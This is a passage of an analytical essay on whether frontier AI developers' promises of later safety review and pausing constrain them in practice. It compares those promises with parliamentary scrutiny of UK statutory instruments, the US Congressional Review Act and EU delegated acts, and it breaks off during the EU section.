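# Do promises of later review constrain frontier AI developers in practice?

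## What it means to promise a decision later

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will detect and handle catastrophic risk from its own models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

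The companies wrote these policies largely for models that did not exist yet. Much of each policy therefore consists of promises to decide something later: to set a standard, to review the policy, or to stop work once a model becomes dangerous enough. Enough of these promises have now come due that we can examine what happened to see whether they constrain the companies that make them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI described the safeguards it expected to need at High but had not yet specified any for Critical, and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Until it specified them, the rule for a Critical model was to halt further development. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, according to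 its *Safety overview* (2026).

The missing Critical safeguards are a deferred decision, meaning a choice that a law or policy leaves for someone to make at a later date, threshold or review.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most deferred decisions in safety frameworks are part of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model reaches it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines the frameworks as ones in which developers "pre-commit" to safety measures on these conditions. Much of the dispute is about how accurate the word "pre-commit" is.

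Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gave an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It concerns a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and the threshold is a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 per cent. A developer whose model reaches that threshold may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs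 appear.

Settling whether a model has reached this threshold would involve making the weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or ask the model questions that an expert adviser should be able to answer. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests in use were question-and-answer tests, and they were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe on this count, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

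Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, each covered model goes through automated tests with score levels the company set in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts. The scores inform this decision but don't determine it. If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The automated tests are close to mechanical, but every later step depends on human judgment.

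### The case for deferring

Karnofsky argues that people can agree on a conditional rule even if they disagree about when a model will have the weapons-advice ability. Some think such a model could appear at any moment, while others think it is a very long way off, if it ever comes. They will struggle to agree on restrictions for today's models, but they can agree to require safeguards only for models that have the ability. People who fear the danger is close expect this rule to bring real safeguards soon, and people who doubt it expect the rule to require little more than testing.

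Early rules would also be badly calibrated. The first frameworks were less than a year old when Karnofsky wrote, and he called the work "experimenting and prototyping". He expected that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. Instead, he sketched a sequence of voluntary policies, then industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation based on whatever had proved practical, which he imagined could come as soon as two years later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. If-then commitments are meant to avoid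 this dilemma by settling the response early and making its timing depend on the evidence.

A promise of this kind can be useful before it falls due. A company that expects to reach a threshold in two years knows what it has to build by then and can hire for it. In a February 2026 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described this "forcing function" as one of the original goals and said that it never needed ironclad commitments, because the embarrassment of falling short was enough.

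In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models.

### Why the due date is the hard part

A company gives up almost nothing when it publishes a framework that promises to stop at some distant threshold. It has to decide whether to keep that promise at about the time when it has the most to lose by stopping. By then it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and rivals may be close behind. The ability that crosses the threshold may well also be the one customers will pay for. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software is useful to attackers, but also to everyone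 who has software to defend.

When the postponed decision comes due, the old disagreement returns. The compromise held because the two sides expected different futures. A manager who supported the rule because they believed the threshold was decades away had, in effect, agreed to pay for some tests. If the threshold is reached in eighteen months, that manager faces a pause they never expected to have to accept, and has good reason to revisit the wording.

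In most cases the company can change the wording of its promise. Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 prompted a long argument about this in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can alter the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky replied that his case had always relied on government policy, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses as well. The 2024 paper supports both claims. This settles what Karnofsky meant, but not how much a company's promise constrained it in the years before any law backed the promise.

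### The five parts of a deferred decision

Promises to decide later differ in what triggers the decision, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, what happens by default, who can refuse, and how freely the promisor can rewrite the promise beforehand.

A trigger can be a date, an event or a threshold. Dates are easy to check, as with OpenAI's commitment to review its framework at least once a year. Capability thresholds have proved much harder to judge. Announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had found them far more ambiguous than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly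 because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The less precisely a trigger is defined, the more the outcome depends on who judges whether it has been met. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes that judgment, and the company's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms. Outside checks on such judgments are weak across the industry. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

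The default is what happens if nobody makes the later decision. It matters because delay and indecision are common, and a default of stopping puts the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared have quite different defaults.

| Developer | Level of risk or capability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt development until safeguards meet a Critical standard |
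| Meta | High | Do not release |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | No public deployment without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed risk assessment, with approval by an independent committee such as the company's AI ethics committee |

Small differences in wording can leave a developer a lot of room to proceed. Amazon promised several times not to deploy a model above its threshold without safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 25 per cent for its policy on pausing development. Amazon had not committed to stop developing such a model, and some of its statements covered only public deployment, so the company might still use the model internally.

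A reviewer may have the power to advise but not to refuse. OpenAI's advisory group can find a model's safeguards insufficient, but the company's leadership can decide without the group, which cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, so the chief executive is not the only one who can refuse. But the board is also part of the company, and the framework gives no outsider an equivalent power.

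Finally, a company can rewrite its framework. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes by the same procedure it uses for releases, with the advisory group making recommendations and the board able to step in. Changes can be reasonable, because the case for deferring a decision is that the company will learn more, and it should be able to use what it learns. But a change undermines the promise when the company loosens a requirement because that requirement is about to constrain it. The two kinds of change can look alike from outside, so the timing of a change and the company's stated reasons for it are important evidence.

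### What would count as constraint

Three questions, taken in order, separate the cases. Did the review happen? Could anyone refuse? Did the outcome change?

Holding a review, having the authority to stop a release, using that authority, and changing the outcome are separate things, though people often assume that one implies the others. A company can hold a thorough review, with expert advisers and a long published report, in which nobody has the authority to stop the release. A board can have that authority and never use it. A review can also change the outcome without a formal refusal, for instance when engineers learn that a safeguard will fail the review and spend another month on it.

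The strongest evidence of constraint would be a decision that went against the company's plans, such as delaying a release, stopping a training run, or building a costly safeguard it would not otherwise have built. This evidence is stronger when the original plan was recorded and the company lost something by changing it. Evidence against constraint would include a deadline that passed without the promised document, a review that left the original plan intact despite unmet requirements, and a threshold that the company redefined or removed as its models approached it. Some findings are weak evidence either way. For example, if a company adds a safeguard that its customers were already demanding, the promise may have had nothing to do with it.

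It is hard to tell whether a check that is rarely or never used constrains anyone. The UK Parliament almost never rejects the detailed rules that ministers put before it. Its members may be approving the rules with little scrutiny, or ministers may be quietly dropping those they expect Parliament to reject. Counting rejections cannot show which explanation is right, so one has to look for drafts that ministers changed or withdrew under pressure. The same is true of a developer whose safety panel has never blocked a release.

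Evidence about companies is also weak because most of it comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. They also cite a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. When a company announces that it delayed a model for safety reasons, outsiders can usually confirm the release date but seldom when the model would otherwise have come out.

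### Why legislatures are a useful comparison

Safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, but legislatures have made similar bargains for much longer and have kept records of them. A parliament passes a law that gives ministers or officials a broad power to make detailed rules later. Members accept such a broad power partly because they are assured that they or their successors will be able to check the rules. Lawyers in Britain call these rules secondary legislation. Each one is a secondary instrument, and the main kind in the United Kingdom is the statutory instrument.

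Legislators defer decisions for much the same reasons Karnofsky gives. Members who disagree about details can still agree on the general power, and they don't want to fix technical standards in a statute before anyone knows what those standards should be. The arrangement also has the same five parts. The trigger is usually the arrival of a new rule, which is far easier to recognise than a dangerous capability. The default depends on the procedure. Some rules stand unless members object, while others have no lasting force unless members approve them.

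The comparison has limits. A legislature that can reject a rule has legal power, and its members do not work for the minister who wrote the rule, so it should probably constrain more than a company's internal panel does. If even legislatures seldom refuse, that is a reason to doubt that weaker checks do much. But most of the rules that legislatures review are minor, and approving those without objection may be sensible. Developers have reached few capability thresholds so far, and the harms at issue are much greater. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

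## How the UK Parliament reviews statutory instruments

Parliament grants the power to make statutory instruments through individual Acts. The Tax Credits Act 2002, for example, let ministers use regulations to change the income thresholds for payments to people on low incomes. This means Parliament does not have to pass a new Act each time a figure needs to change.

Each Act also fixes how Parliament will check the instruments, so members may have settled the procedure decades before a minister uses the power. Ministers used powers from 221 Acts, the oldest from 1939, in the first six months of the session that began in November 2023 (England, 2024, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*). England works for the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament and collects much of the data on this subject.

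From the early 1990s to 2015, the United Kingdom typically produced 3,000 to 3,500 statutory instruments a year. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, reports that only about 1,200 of them were subject to any check in Parliament.

### The negative and affirmative procedures

About three-quarters of the instruments that go before Parliament follow the negative procedure. The minister signs the instrument into law and then formally presents it to Parliament, which is called "laying" it. It stays in force unless the elected House of Commons or the unelected House of Lords votes to annul it within 40 days, not counting breaks of more than four days. If either House does so, the government must revoke it. The instrument can take effect before the 40 days are up, although by convention ministers try to lay it at least 21 days before it takes effect.

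Under the affirmative procedure, the minister usually lays a draft and cannot sign it until both Houses approve. In urgent cases the instrument takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Roughly a tenth of all instruments laid, mostly on tax and spending, go only to the Commons.

On paper, the affirmative procedure is by far the stronger check, because the instrument falls unless Parliament approves it. In the Commons, however, the government normally has a majority, and MPs usually debate these drafts in a small committee that meets once, for up to 90 minutes. Party managers in effect choose its members. The committee votes only on whether it has "considered" the instrument, and the full House then approves the draft, generally without further debate.

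Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, measured the length of debates on statutory instruments in the 2019–21 session. The median Commons debate on affirmative instruments took 20 minutes, and 37 debates took ten minutes or less. When MPs secured a debate on a negative instrument, the median was 70 minutes. Vangimalla and West suggest that members examine instruments more closely when they have chosen to debate them than when the procedure requires a debate.

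### Who controls the time

An MP who wants to annul a negative instrument tables a motion known as a "prayer". The motion has no guaranteed time for debate, because a standing rule of the Commons gives government business priority. Unless an opposition party gives up one of its own allotted days, the government, which includes the minister whose instrument is being challenged, decides whether and when MPs debate the motion.

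In *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, Fowler (2023) counted how many of the negative instruments that MPs challenged were debated in the Commons.

| Session | Instruments challenged | Instruments debated |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–21 | 13 | 8 |
| 2021–22 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–23, to 16 March 2023 | 8 | 1 |

Over the three sessions, MPs challenged 28 instruments and debated 11. Broad support for a motion did little to secure a debate. In early 2023, 52 MPs from five parties signed a motion against an order that blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition, but the deadline for annulling the order passed without a debate on it. MPs had held an emergency debate on the government's decision soon after ministers announced it, but Fowler notes that such debates are hard to obtain and don't examine the legal text.

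Five of the eight instruments debated in 2019–21 had also passed the 40-day limit by the time they were debated, according to Fox and Fowler (2021), *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. The Leader of the Opposition challenged eleven instruments in that session and got debates on seven, although governments have said that they always find time when the Leader of the Opposition asks for it. Fox and Fowler considered the legal effect of a late vote against an instrument untested. But according to the page *Non-fatal motion (prayer) to object to the instrument tabled (House of Commons)* in Parliament's own database, a late motion "can only object to the instrument, rather than stop it".

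The Lords have more freedom because the government does not control their timetable in the same way. They usually find time for a challenge, and in 2019–21 they debated motions on 16 negative instruments.

### All or nothing

With a few exceptions, such as census orders, neither House can amend a statutory instrument. A member who objects to one paragraph must either accept it or vote against the whole instrument. Lord Newby, who led the Liberal Democrats in the Lords, told the Constitution Committee that without some power to amend, "the whole thing is a pretty fair charade". Lord Hope, who was convenor of the independent crossbench peers, called many of the debates "empty shadowboxing".

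There are reasonable arguments for the rule against amending instruments. Parliament delegates details to save time, and letting members reopen each one would defeat that purpose. Baroness Smith, then Labour's leader in the Lords, warned that members would use amendments to repeat arguments they had lost when the original Act was passed. Ministers can also respond to criticism by withdrawing a draft and laying a revised one, or by replacing an instrument already in force. The Constitution Committee did not propose a power to amend. A private member's bill to allow conditional amendments passed the Lords in June 2025 and had its formal first reading in the Commons in July, but had gone no further by the time of Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*.

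The all-or-nothing vote is hardest for the Lords. The Commons can usually override them after a delay if they reject an ordinary bill, but not if they reject a statutory instrument, so the unelected chamber can block a rule that the elected one has approved. Peers have mostly avoided using this power for that reason. A joint committee of both Houses concluded in 2006 that the Lords should not reject instruments regularly but might do so in exceptional circumstances, such as when an instrument contained matters that belonged in an Act. It also said that opposition parties should not defeat an instrument merely because they disagreed with it.

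It is disputed how binding this restraint is. In 1994 the Lords formally affirmed their "unfettered freedom" to vote on such legislation. In *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016), the House of Lords Constitution Committee doubted that the practice was a constitutional convention, since members did not agree on what it required. The committee preferred to call it "long-established practice".

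### Skeleton bills

These later checks matter more when an Act leaves more of the policy to statutory instruments. The Study of Parliament Group (1996), a body of academics and parliamentary officials, described "skeleton bills" as, in effect, only a means of delegating extensive powers. With such a bill, a minister presents the outline of a policy to Parliament and leaves most of the substance to instruments. The group's example was an education bill of 1993–94. A Lords committee had identified part of that bill as a skeleton because it left the Secretary of State to determine the legislation.

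Lords committees have complained about the practice ever since. In July 2015 the chairs of two committees wrote to the Leader of the House of Commons, saying that ministers should introduce skeleton bills "only when absolutely necessary" and with a full justification. The following year the Constitution Committee described a trend under successive governments towards broad and poorly defined powers, including powers to amend or repeal Acts by instrument. Ministers were using instruments for questions of policy and principle as well as administrative detail.

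The committee also explained that a minister who expects trouble over a policy has a reason to leave it out of the bill and put it in an instrument later, because Parliament spends far less time on an instrument than on a bill, can't amend it and hardly ever rejects it. Members who pass a skeleton bill therefore give up the power to amend the policy line by line and get a weaker check in return.

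### How often Parliament has refused

In an April 2016 lecture at King's College London, Igor Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 statutory instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000 (Mitchell, *The dangers of delegated legislation*). This is the best-known figure on the subject, and the Constitution Committee had published the same count a month before the lecture.

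In its 2018 report, the committee instead gave a figure of 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments, 11 by the Commons and five by the Lords. That figure comes from a 2014 Hansard Society book, so it excludes the tax credits regulations that the Lords refused to approve in October 2015. Adding those regulations brings the Lords' count to six and the total to 17.

The six statutory instruments that the House of Lords has rejected are an order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia (1968), two instruments on elections in London (2000), an order on casino licences (2007), an order on legal aid (2012) and the tax credits regulations (2015). The Cabinet Office's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) counted these as five occasions because peers rejected the two London instruments together.

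The Commons record is less clear. Fox and Fowler say that MPs have rejected six instruments under the negative procedure since 1946: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. The last was an order on the price of paraffin, and the Constitution Committee said the vote apparently resulted from confusion among the government's own MPs. But Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, contains a list that the government gave the Lords that year. The list includes further rejections in 1970, 1975 and 1977 but omits the four from 1951, and the government warned at the time that it might be incomplete.

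Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a rejection. The 2002 list has 17 entries for the Commons, which matches Judge's 17 only by coincidence. In six of them the government itself asked MPs to reject the instrument, including four orders on constituency boundaries in 1969. Two more concerned immigration rules, which are not statutory instruments, and in another the Speaker refused to hold a vote because the copy was defective. Removing those nine, then adding the four from 1951 and a defeat in March 1979 that the Constitution Committee mentions, gives 13 for the Commons, fairly close to the Hansard Society's 11. Even with every disputed entry included, the total for both Houses is 28, less than 0.02 per cent.

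The choice of denominator changes the rate by about as much. The 170,000 instruments include many that Parliament had no opportunity to reject. Between 1997 and early 2016, ministers laid about 23,000 instruments before Parliament, of which the Lords rejected five and the Commons none. That is one in 4,600, about twice Judge's rate.

The total does not appear to have risen since 2015. In the spring of 2026, the page *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law approved (House of Lords)* in Parliament's database listed no successful Lords motion against a draft affirmative instrument. *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine such motions that peers defeated between December 2018 and July 2025, on subjects including voter identification and the policing of protest. Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026) records that on 4 February 2026 peers defeated another,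 against regulations on interference with national infrastructure, by 295 votes to 62. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions tagged ‘Objection to Statutory Instrument’* shows that MPs were still objecting to negative instruments in March 2026, but the last one they rejected was the paraffin order of 1979.

### The tax credits vote of 2015

The best-documented refusal began in September 2015, when ministers laid regulations before Parliament. These would have lowered the income at which people started to lose their tax credits and made the payments shrink faster as earnings rose above that threshold. The government expected to save £4.4 billion. The Commons approved the regulations on 15 September by 325 votes to 290, and on 20 October MPs voted down a motion calling on the government to reverse the cuts.

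The Lords considered the regulations on 26 October. Peers voted 310 to 99 against a Liberal Democrat amendment that would have rejected them outright. They then passed two amendments under which the House would not consider the regulations until the government had met certain conditions. One, passed by 307 votes to 277, required ministers to respond to an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. The other, passed by 289 votes to 272, also required a scheme to protect existing claimants in full for at least three years.

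This device was new. Baroness Hollis, who moved the second of these amendments, insisted that it only delayed the regulations. Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, thought it fatal in practice because peers were holding up the regulations until their demands were met. The outcome favours Strathclyde's reading, since the government postponed the measure and then abandoned it.

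Ministers had acted within the law. MPs later suggested to Strathclyde that Parliament had granted the power so that ministers could vary the benefit, not make cuts on this scale. Strathclyde replied that this had probably been the original intention, but that the wording of the 2002 Act allowed what the government proposed. The Act gave ministers more power than many of the members who passed it realised, and a vote in the Lords thirteen years later stopped ministers from using it.

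The government responded by asking Strathclyde to review the Lords' powers. Strathclyde published three options within two months of the vote. Parliament could remove the Lords from the process, the Lords could pass a resolution restricting their own veto, or a new law could let the Commons override the Lords by voting a second time. Strathclyde recommended the override, arguing that the existing convention had become so flexible that it was "barely a convention at all".

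The Constitution Committee replied that the government had asked Strathclyde about the balance between the two Houses, when the real problem was the balance between Parliament and ministers. Because the government usually controls the Commons, a Commons override would in practice allow ministers to disregard the Lords and give them even more reason to write broad powers into bills. The committee also noted that a defeated government could already lay the same instrument again, or a modified one, and ask the Lords to reconsider.

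The Lords kept their veto and were still voting in 2026 on motions to use it. But after the government lost a vote in the Lords, its first response was to look for ways to weaken the House. Peers who want to keep the veto therefore have a reason to use it sparingly.

### Does rare rejection mean weak scrutiny?

In its 2018 report the Constitution Committee concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat, and with no power to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping". The rejection figures seem to support this conclusion, but they would be similar if the system worked well.

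One reason is that most instruments are routine. Between 2003 and 2015, the Lords committee that examines the policy behind each instrument, now called the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, looked at 11,603 instruments and drew 718 of them, about 6 per cent, to the special attention of the House. Those 718 were not necessarily bad rules, because the committee usually reported an instrument for being politically important or likely to affect public policy. The Lords rejected two instruments over the same period.

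Ministers may also drop or change instruments that they expect to lose. In July 2015 the government withdrew an order that would have relaxed the ban on hunting with dogs, reportedly because it feared defeat in the Commons, even though MPs had not rejected an instrument for more than 35 years. Counts of rejected instruments do not include this withdrawal. The Constitution Committee argued that the Lords' veto has a similar effect, because officials know about it when they draft instruments.

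Committee reports have occasionally stopped a measure without a vote. In 1995 the Home Office wanted to let discos charge for admission on Sundays and stay open later. It had to use a special procedure for removing regulations, under which a committee in each House examines a proposal before the minister lays a final draft. Both committees reported that the proposal should not go ahead in that form, and the Study of Parliament Group judged that they had effectively stopped it. Committees have more influence before the final draft because the government can still change the text.

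A similar arrangement for Brexit legislation quickly produced more modest results. From 2018 a committee in each House could recommend that the government move a proposed instrument from the negative to the affirmative procedure. By mid-November of that year the Lords committee had considered 61 proposals and recommended the change for six. The government had accepted four of those recommendations and not yet answered the other two. It could refuse a recommendation but had to explain why. The committees won more debates this way, rather than changes to the rules themselves.

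Peers can also pass a "regret" motion, which criticises an instrument without stopping it. Vangimalla and West say these motions can have significant political consequences. Their example is a January 2022 motion on court enforcement fees, which the Lords debated five weeks after the regulations came into force. A regret motion puts pressure on a minister who cares about the criticism, but the minister still decides what to do.

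Ministers do not seem to regularly abandon instruments once they have laid them. England's data for the first six months of the 2023–24 session show that they withdrew 7 of the 459 they had laid, or 1.5 per cent, and laid 6 of those 7 again, so they abandoned at most one. The data are weaker evidence about whether ministers give way by changing the text, because a minister who re-lays an instrument may have corrected a typing error or rewritten the clause that members disliked. The data also leave out anything that ministers dropped before laying it, which is when a cautious minister would be most likely to act.

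Even so, 7 withdrawals in half a year is a much higher rate than 17 rejections in 65 years. If even a small fraction of withdrawals are real concessions, Parliament has changed more instruments by pressure than by voting them down.

Whether 17 rejections is a good record for Parliament depends on how many instruments deserved rejection, which nobody knows. The table assumes that Parliament was right in all 17 cases, which is a generous assumption given the confusion over paraffin.

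| Share of 170,000 instruments that deserved rejection | Number | Share of them that Parliament caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,700 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 170 | 10% |
| 0.02% | 34 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 17 | 100% |

Parliament's rejection rate of 0.01 per cent does not show what share of bad instruments it caught, because that depends on how many there were. If one instrument in a hundred was bad enough to reject, Parliament missed 99 per cent of them. If only one in five thousand was, it caught half, which would be a respectable record given how little time it has.

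The rejection rate is even harder to interpret because ministers may drop rules they expect Parliament to reject. Suppose ministers think of 100 rules that Parliament ought to refuse. If they ignore the risk of defeat and lay all 100 before Parliament, it might reject 17 and let 83 become law. If they fear defeat, they might drop 83 and lay only the 17 they wrongly expect to pass, all of which Parliament rejects. There are 17 rejections on record in both cases, even though none of the 100 rules becomes law in the second.

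The instruments that members tried to stop provide better evidence. Between 1997 and early 2016 the government lost 16 per cent of the Lords votes on motions to reject an instrument. A minister facing such a vote had some reason to worry, although the Lords have defeated every such motion put to a vote since 2018, which suggests that the risk has fallen. In the Commons, 17 of the 28 negative instruments that MPs challenged between December 2019 and March 2023 were never debated, and a minister who can keep a challenge off the timetable has little need to consider how MPs would vote.

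## Vetoes in Washington and Brussels, and laws that expire unless renewed

The UK Parliament may reject so few statutory instruments partly because ministers usually control the House of Commons. The United States is a useful place to test this idea, because the party that wrote a rule often loses power soon afterwards. If it matters whether the reviewer is the rule-maker's ally, Congress should overturn more rules after such a change of power than at other times.

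### How Congress overturns a rule

US federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year under powers from Congress. Since 1996 the Congressional Review Act has required them to send each final rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Members then have 60 days, not counting recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval, as Hay explains in *A Lookback at the Law* (2024). Each resolution covers one rule and must overturn all of it. If both chambers pass it by a simple majority and the president signs it, the rule loses its force. The agency then cannot issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

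A British minister can often keep a challenge off the timetable, but the American Act makes this hard in the Senate. If a committee has not reported on a resolution within 20 days, 30 of the 100 senators can remove it from the committee. Debate can last at most ten hours, senators cannot propose amendments, and a vote must follow. The resolution needs only a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome the minority's delaying tactic, the filibuster.

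The last step, getting the president's signature, is the hardest. The president appoints the people who run most agencies, so signing a resolution normally means overturning a rule that the president's own administration wrote. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

This obstacle disappears when the White House changes party. Under a provision known as the lookback, rules that Congress receives in the last 60 working days of a session get a fresh review period in the next one. A newly elected Congress can therefore pass resolutions rejecting the old president's last rules and send those resolutions to a new president who has no reason to protect the rules.

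Agencies do not always give Congress the time the Act requires. Major rules, those with large economic effects, must normally wait 60 days before they take effect. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules from Joe Biden's presidency had start dates that were too early, although the agencies had claimed no exception. In some cases the start date had passed before Congress received the rule.

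### Forty-three rules in thirty years

The dated list in GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* contains 43 overturned rules.

| Year | President who signed | Rules overturned | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017 | Trump | 15 | Obama (14), Trump (1) |
| 2018 | Trump | 1 | Obama |
| 2021 | Biden | 3 | Trump |
| 2025 | Trump | 22 | Biden |
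| 2026, to April | Trump | 1 | Biden |

*The Congressional Review Act*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for tighter control of agencies, puts the number of rules submitted by June 2025 at 91,730. Congress had overturned 36 of them, or about one in 2,500. It has overturned seven more since, but the rate is still below one in 2,000. That is four or five times the UK rate, though the two totals cover different kinds of rule.

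The timing matters more than the average, because 41 of the 43 rules were overturned in 2001, 2017, 2021 or 2025, each the first year of a president from a different party than their predecessor. No rules were overturned in 25 of the 31 calendar years from 1996 to 2026. All but one of the overturned rules came from an earlier administration of the other party. The exception was a July 2017 rule on arbitration in consumer finance, which an independent agency had issued. No president has yet signed a resolution against a rule from one of their own departments.

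A change of party does not guarantee that rules will be overturned. Democrats took over the White House in 2009 with majorities in both chambers of Congress, but Barack Obama signed no disapproval resolutions, as Brugger notes in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026).

Presidents have vetoed 17 other resolutions, 11 of them in 2023 and 2024 under Biden, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. All 17 rules survived. Congress has therefore voted to overturn a rule about 60 times, and presidents have blocked more than a quarter of those attempts.

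Members seem well aware that most resolutions fail. They introduced 253 between 1996 and 2022, of which 26 passed both chambers and 20 became law. Hay cites a 2023 study by Balla, Dooling and Perez, which found that members introduced 71 per cent of resolutions outside the lookback period, when there was little chance of success. The study describes this as "position taking", a way for members to put their opposition on record.

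This is fairly strong evidence that independence matters. The procedure and the required majorities stayed the same, but the results changed sharply when the person who had to sign was no longer the rule-maker's ally.

But the new president is an opponent of the rule-maker, not a neutral judge. Of the 22 actions overturned in 2025, 18 concerned the environment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Many were minor, such as a restriction on motor vehicles in a single national park. They were overturned largely because of who had issued them and when, which is little evidence of whether they were the worst rules of the Biden years.

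### What the American veto did to agencies

Agencies plan around the likely start of the lookback period. The Biden administration finished its most prominent rules early in 2024, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, so Congress could not use the lookback against them. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the Regulatory Review article, had run the White House office that managed this timing, so he had an interest in calling it a success. But those rules are not on GAO's list, which supports his claim.

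The effort worked less well where agencies did not control the date. Campaign groups had won court orders requiring agencies to issue certain rules by deadlines that fell within the lookback period. Five of those rules were among the 22 that Congress overturned. Those five lasted only months, and overturning them also barred the agencies from issuing similar ones.

The threat of a veto has occasionally been enough to get a rule suspended. In 1998 members of both chambers introduced a resolution against a rule on home health care agencies, and the Health Care Financing Administration suspended the rule. Hay treats this as one of the best-known cases of members using the Act as leverage. Counts of overturned rules do not include it, and it happened without a change of president.

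Since 2025 Congress has also stretched the Act to cover older decisions. Nine of that year's 22 disapprovals did not follow the usual procedure, including three that overturned waivers letting California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules under the Act.

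The other six were plans for managing federal land. The Biden administration had not submitted them because it did not think they were rules. In 2025 Republican members asked GAO whether they were. GAO decided they were, and the time limit for review started on the date of its decision. The oldest plan dated from 2022. In April 2026 Congress overturned another old decision, a 2023 order restricting mining in a Minnesota national forest. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out that if an agency never submits a decision, the time limit never starts and so cannot expire.

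In these cases, the reviewer rather than the rule-maker loosened the terms of the review. Congress, with a friendly president, could overrule its own advisers on what it was entitled to reject.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take their majorities in January under a Republican president. In 2025 and early 2026, they tried to overturn Trump administration rules but did not pass a single resolution. With majorities they may well pass some, but the record so far suggests that the president will veto them.

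### Objections to delegated acts in the European Union

In the European Union, the reviewers are always separate from the rule-maker, not just after an election. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes detailed rules called delegated acts under powers that EU laws give it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers can each block a delegated act by objecting to it, and nobody can veto the objection.

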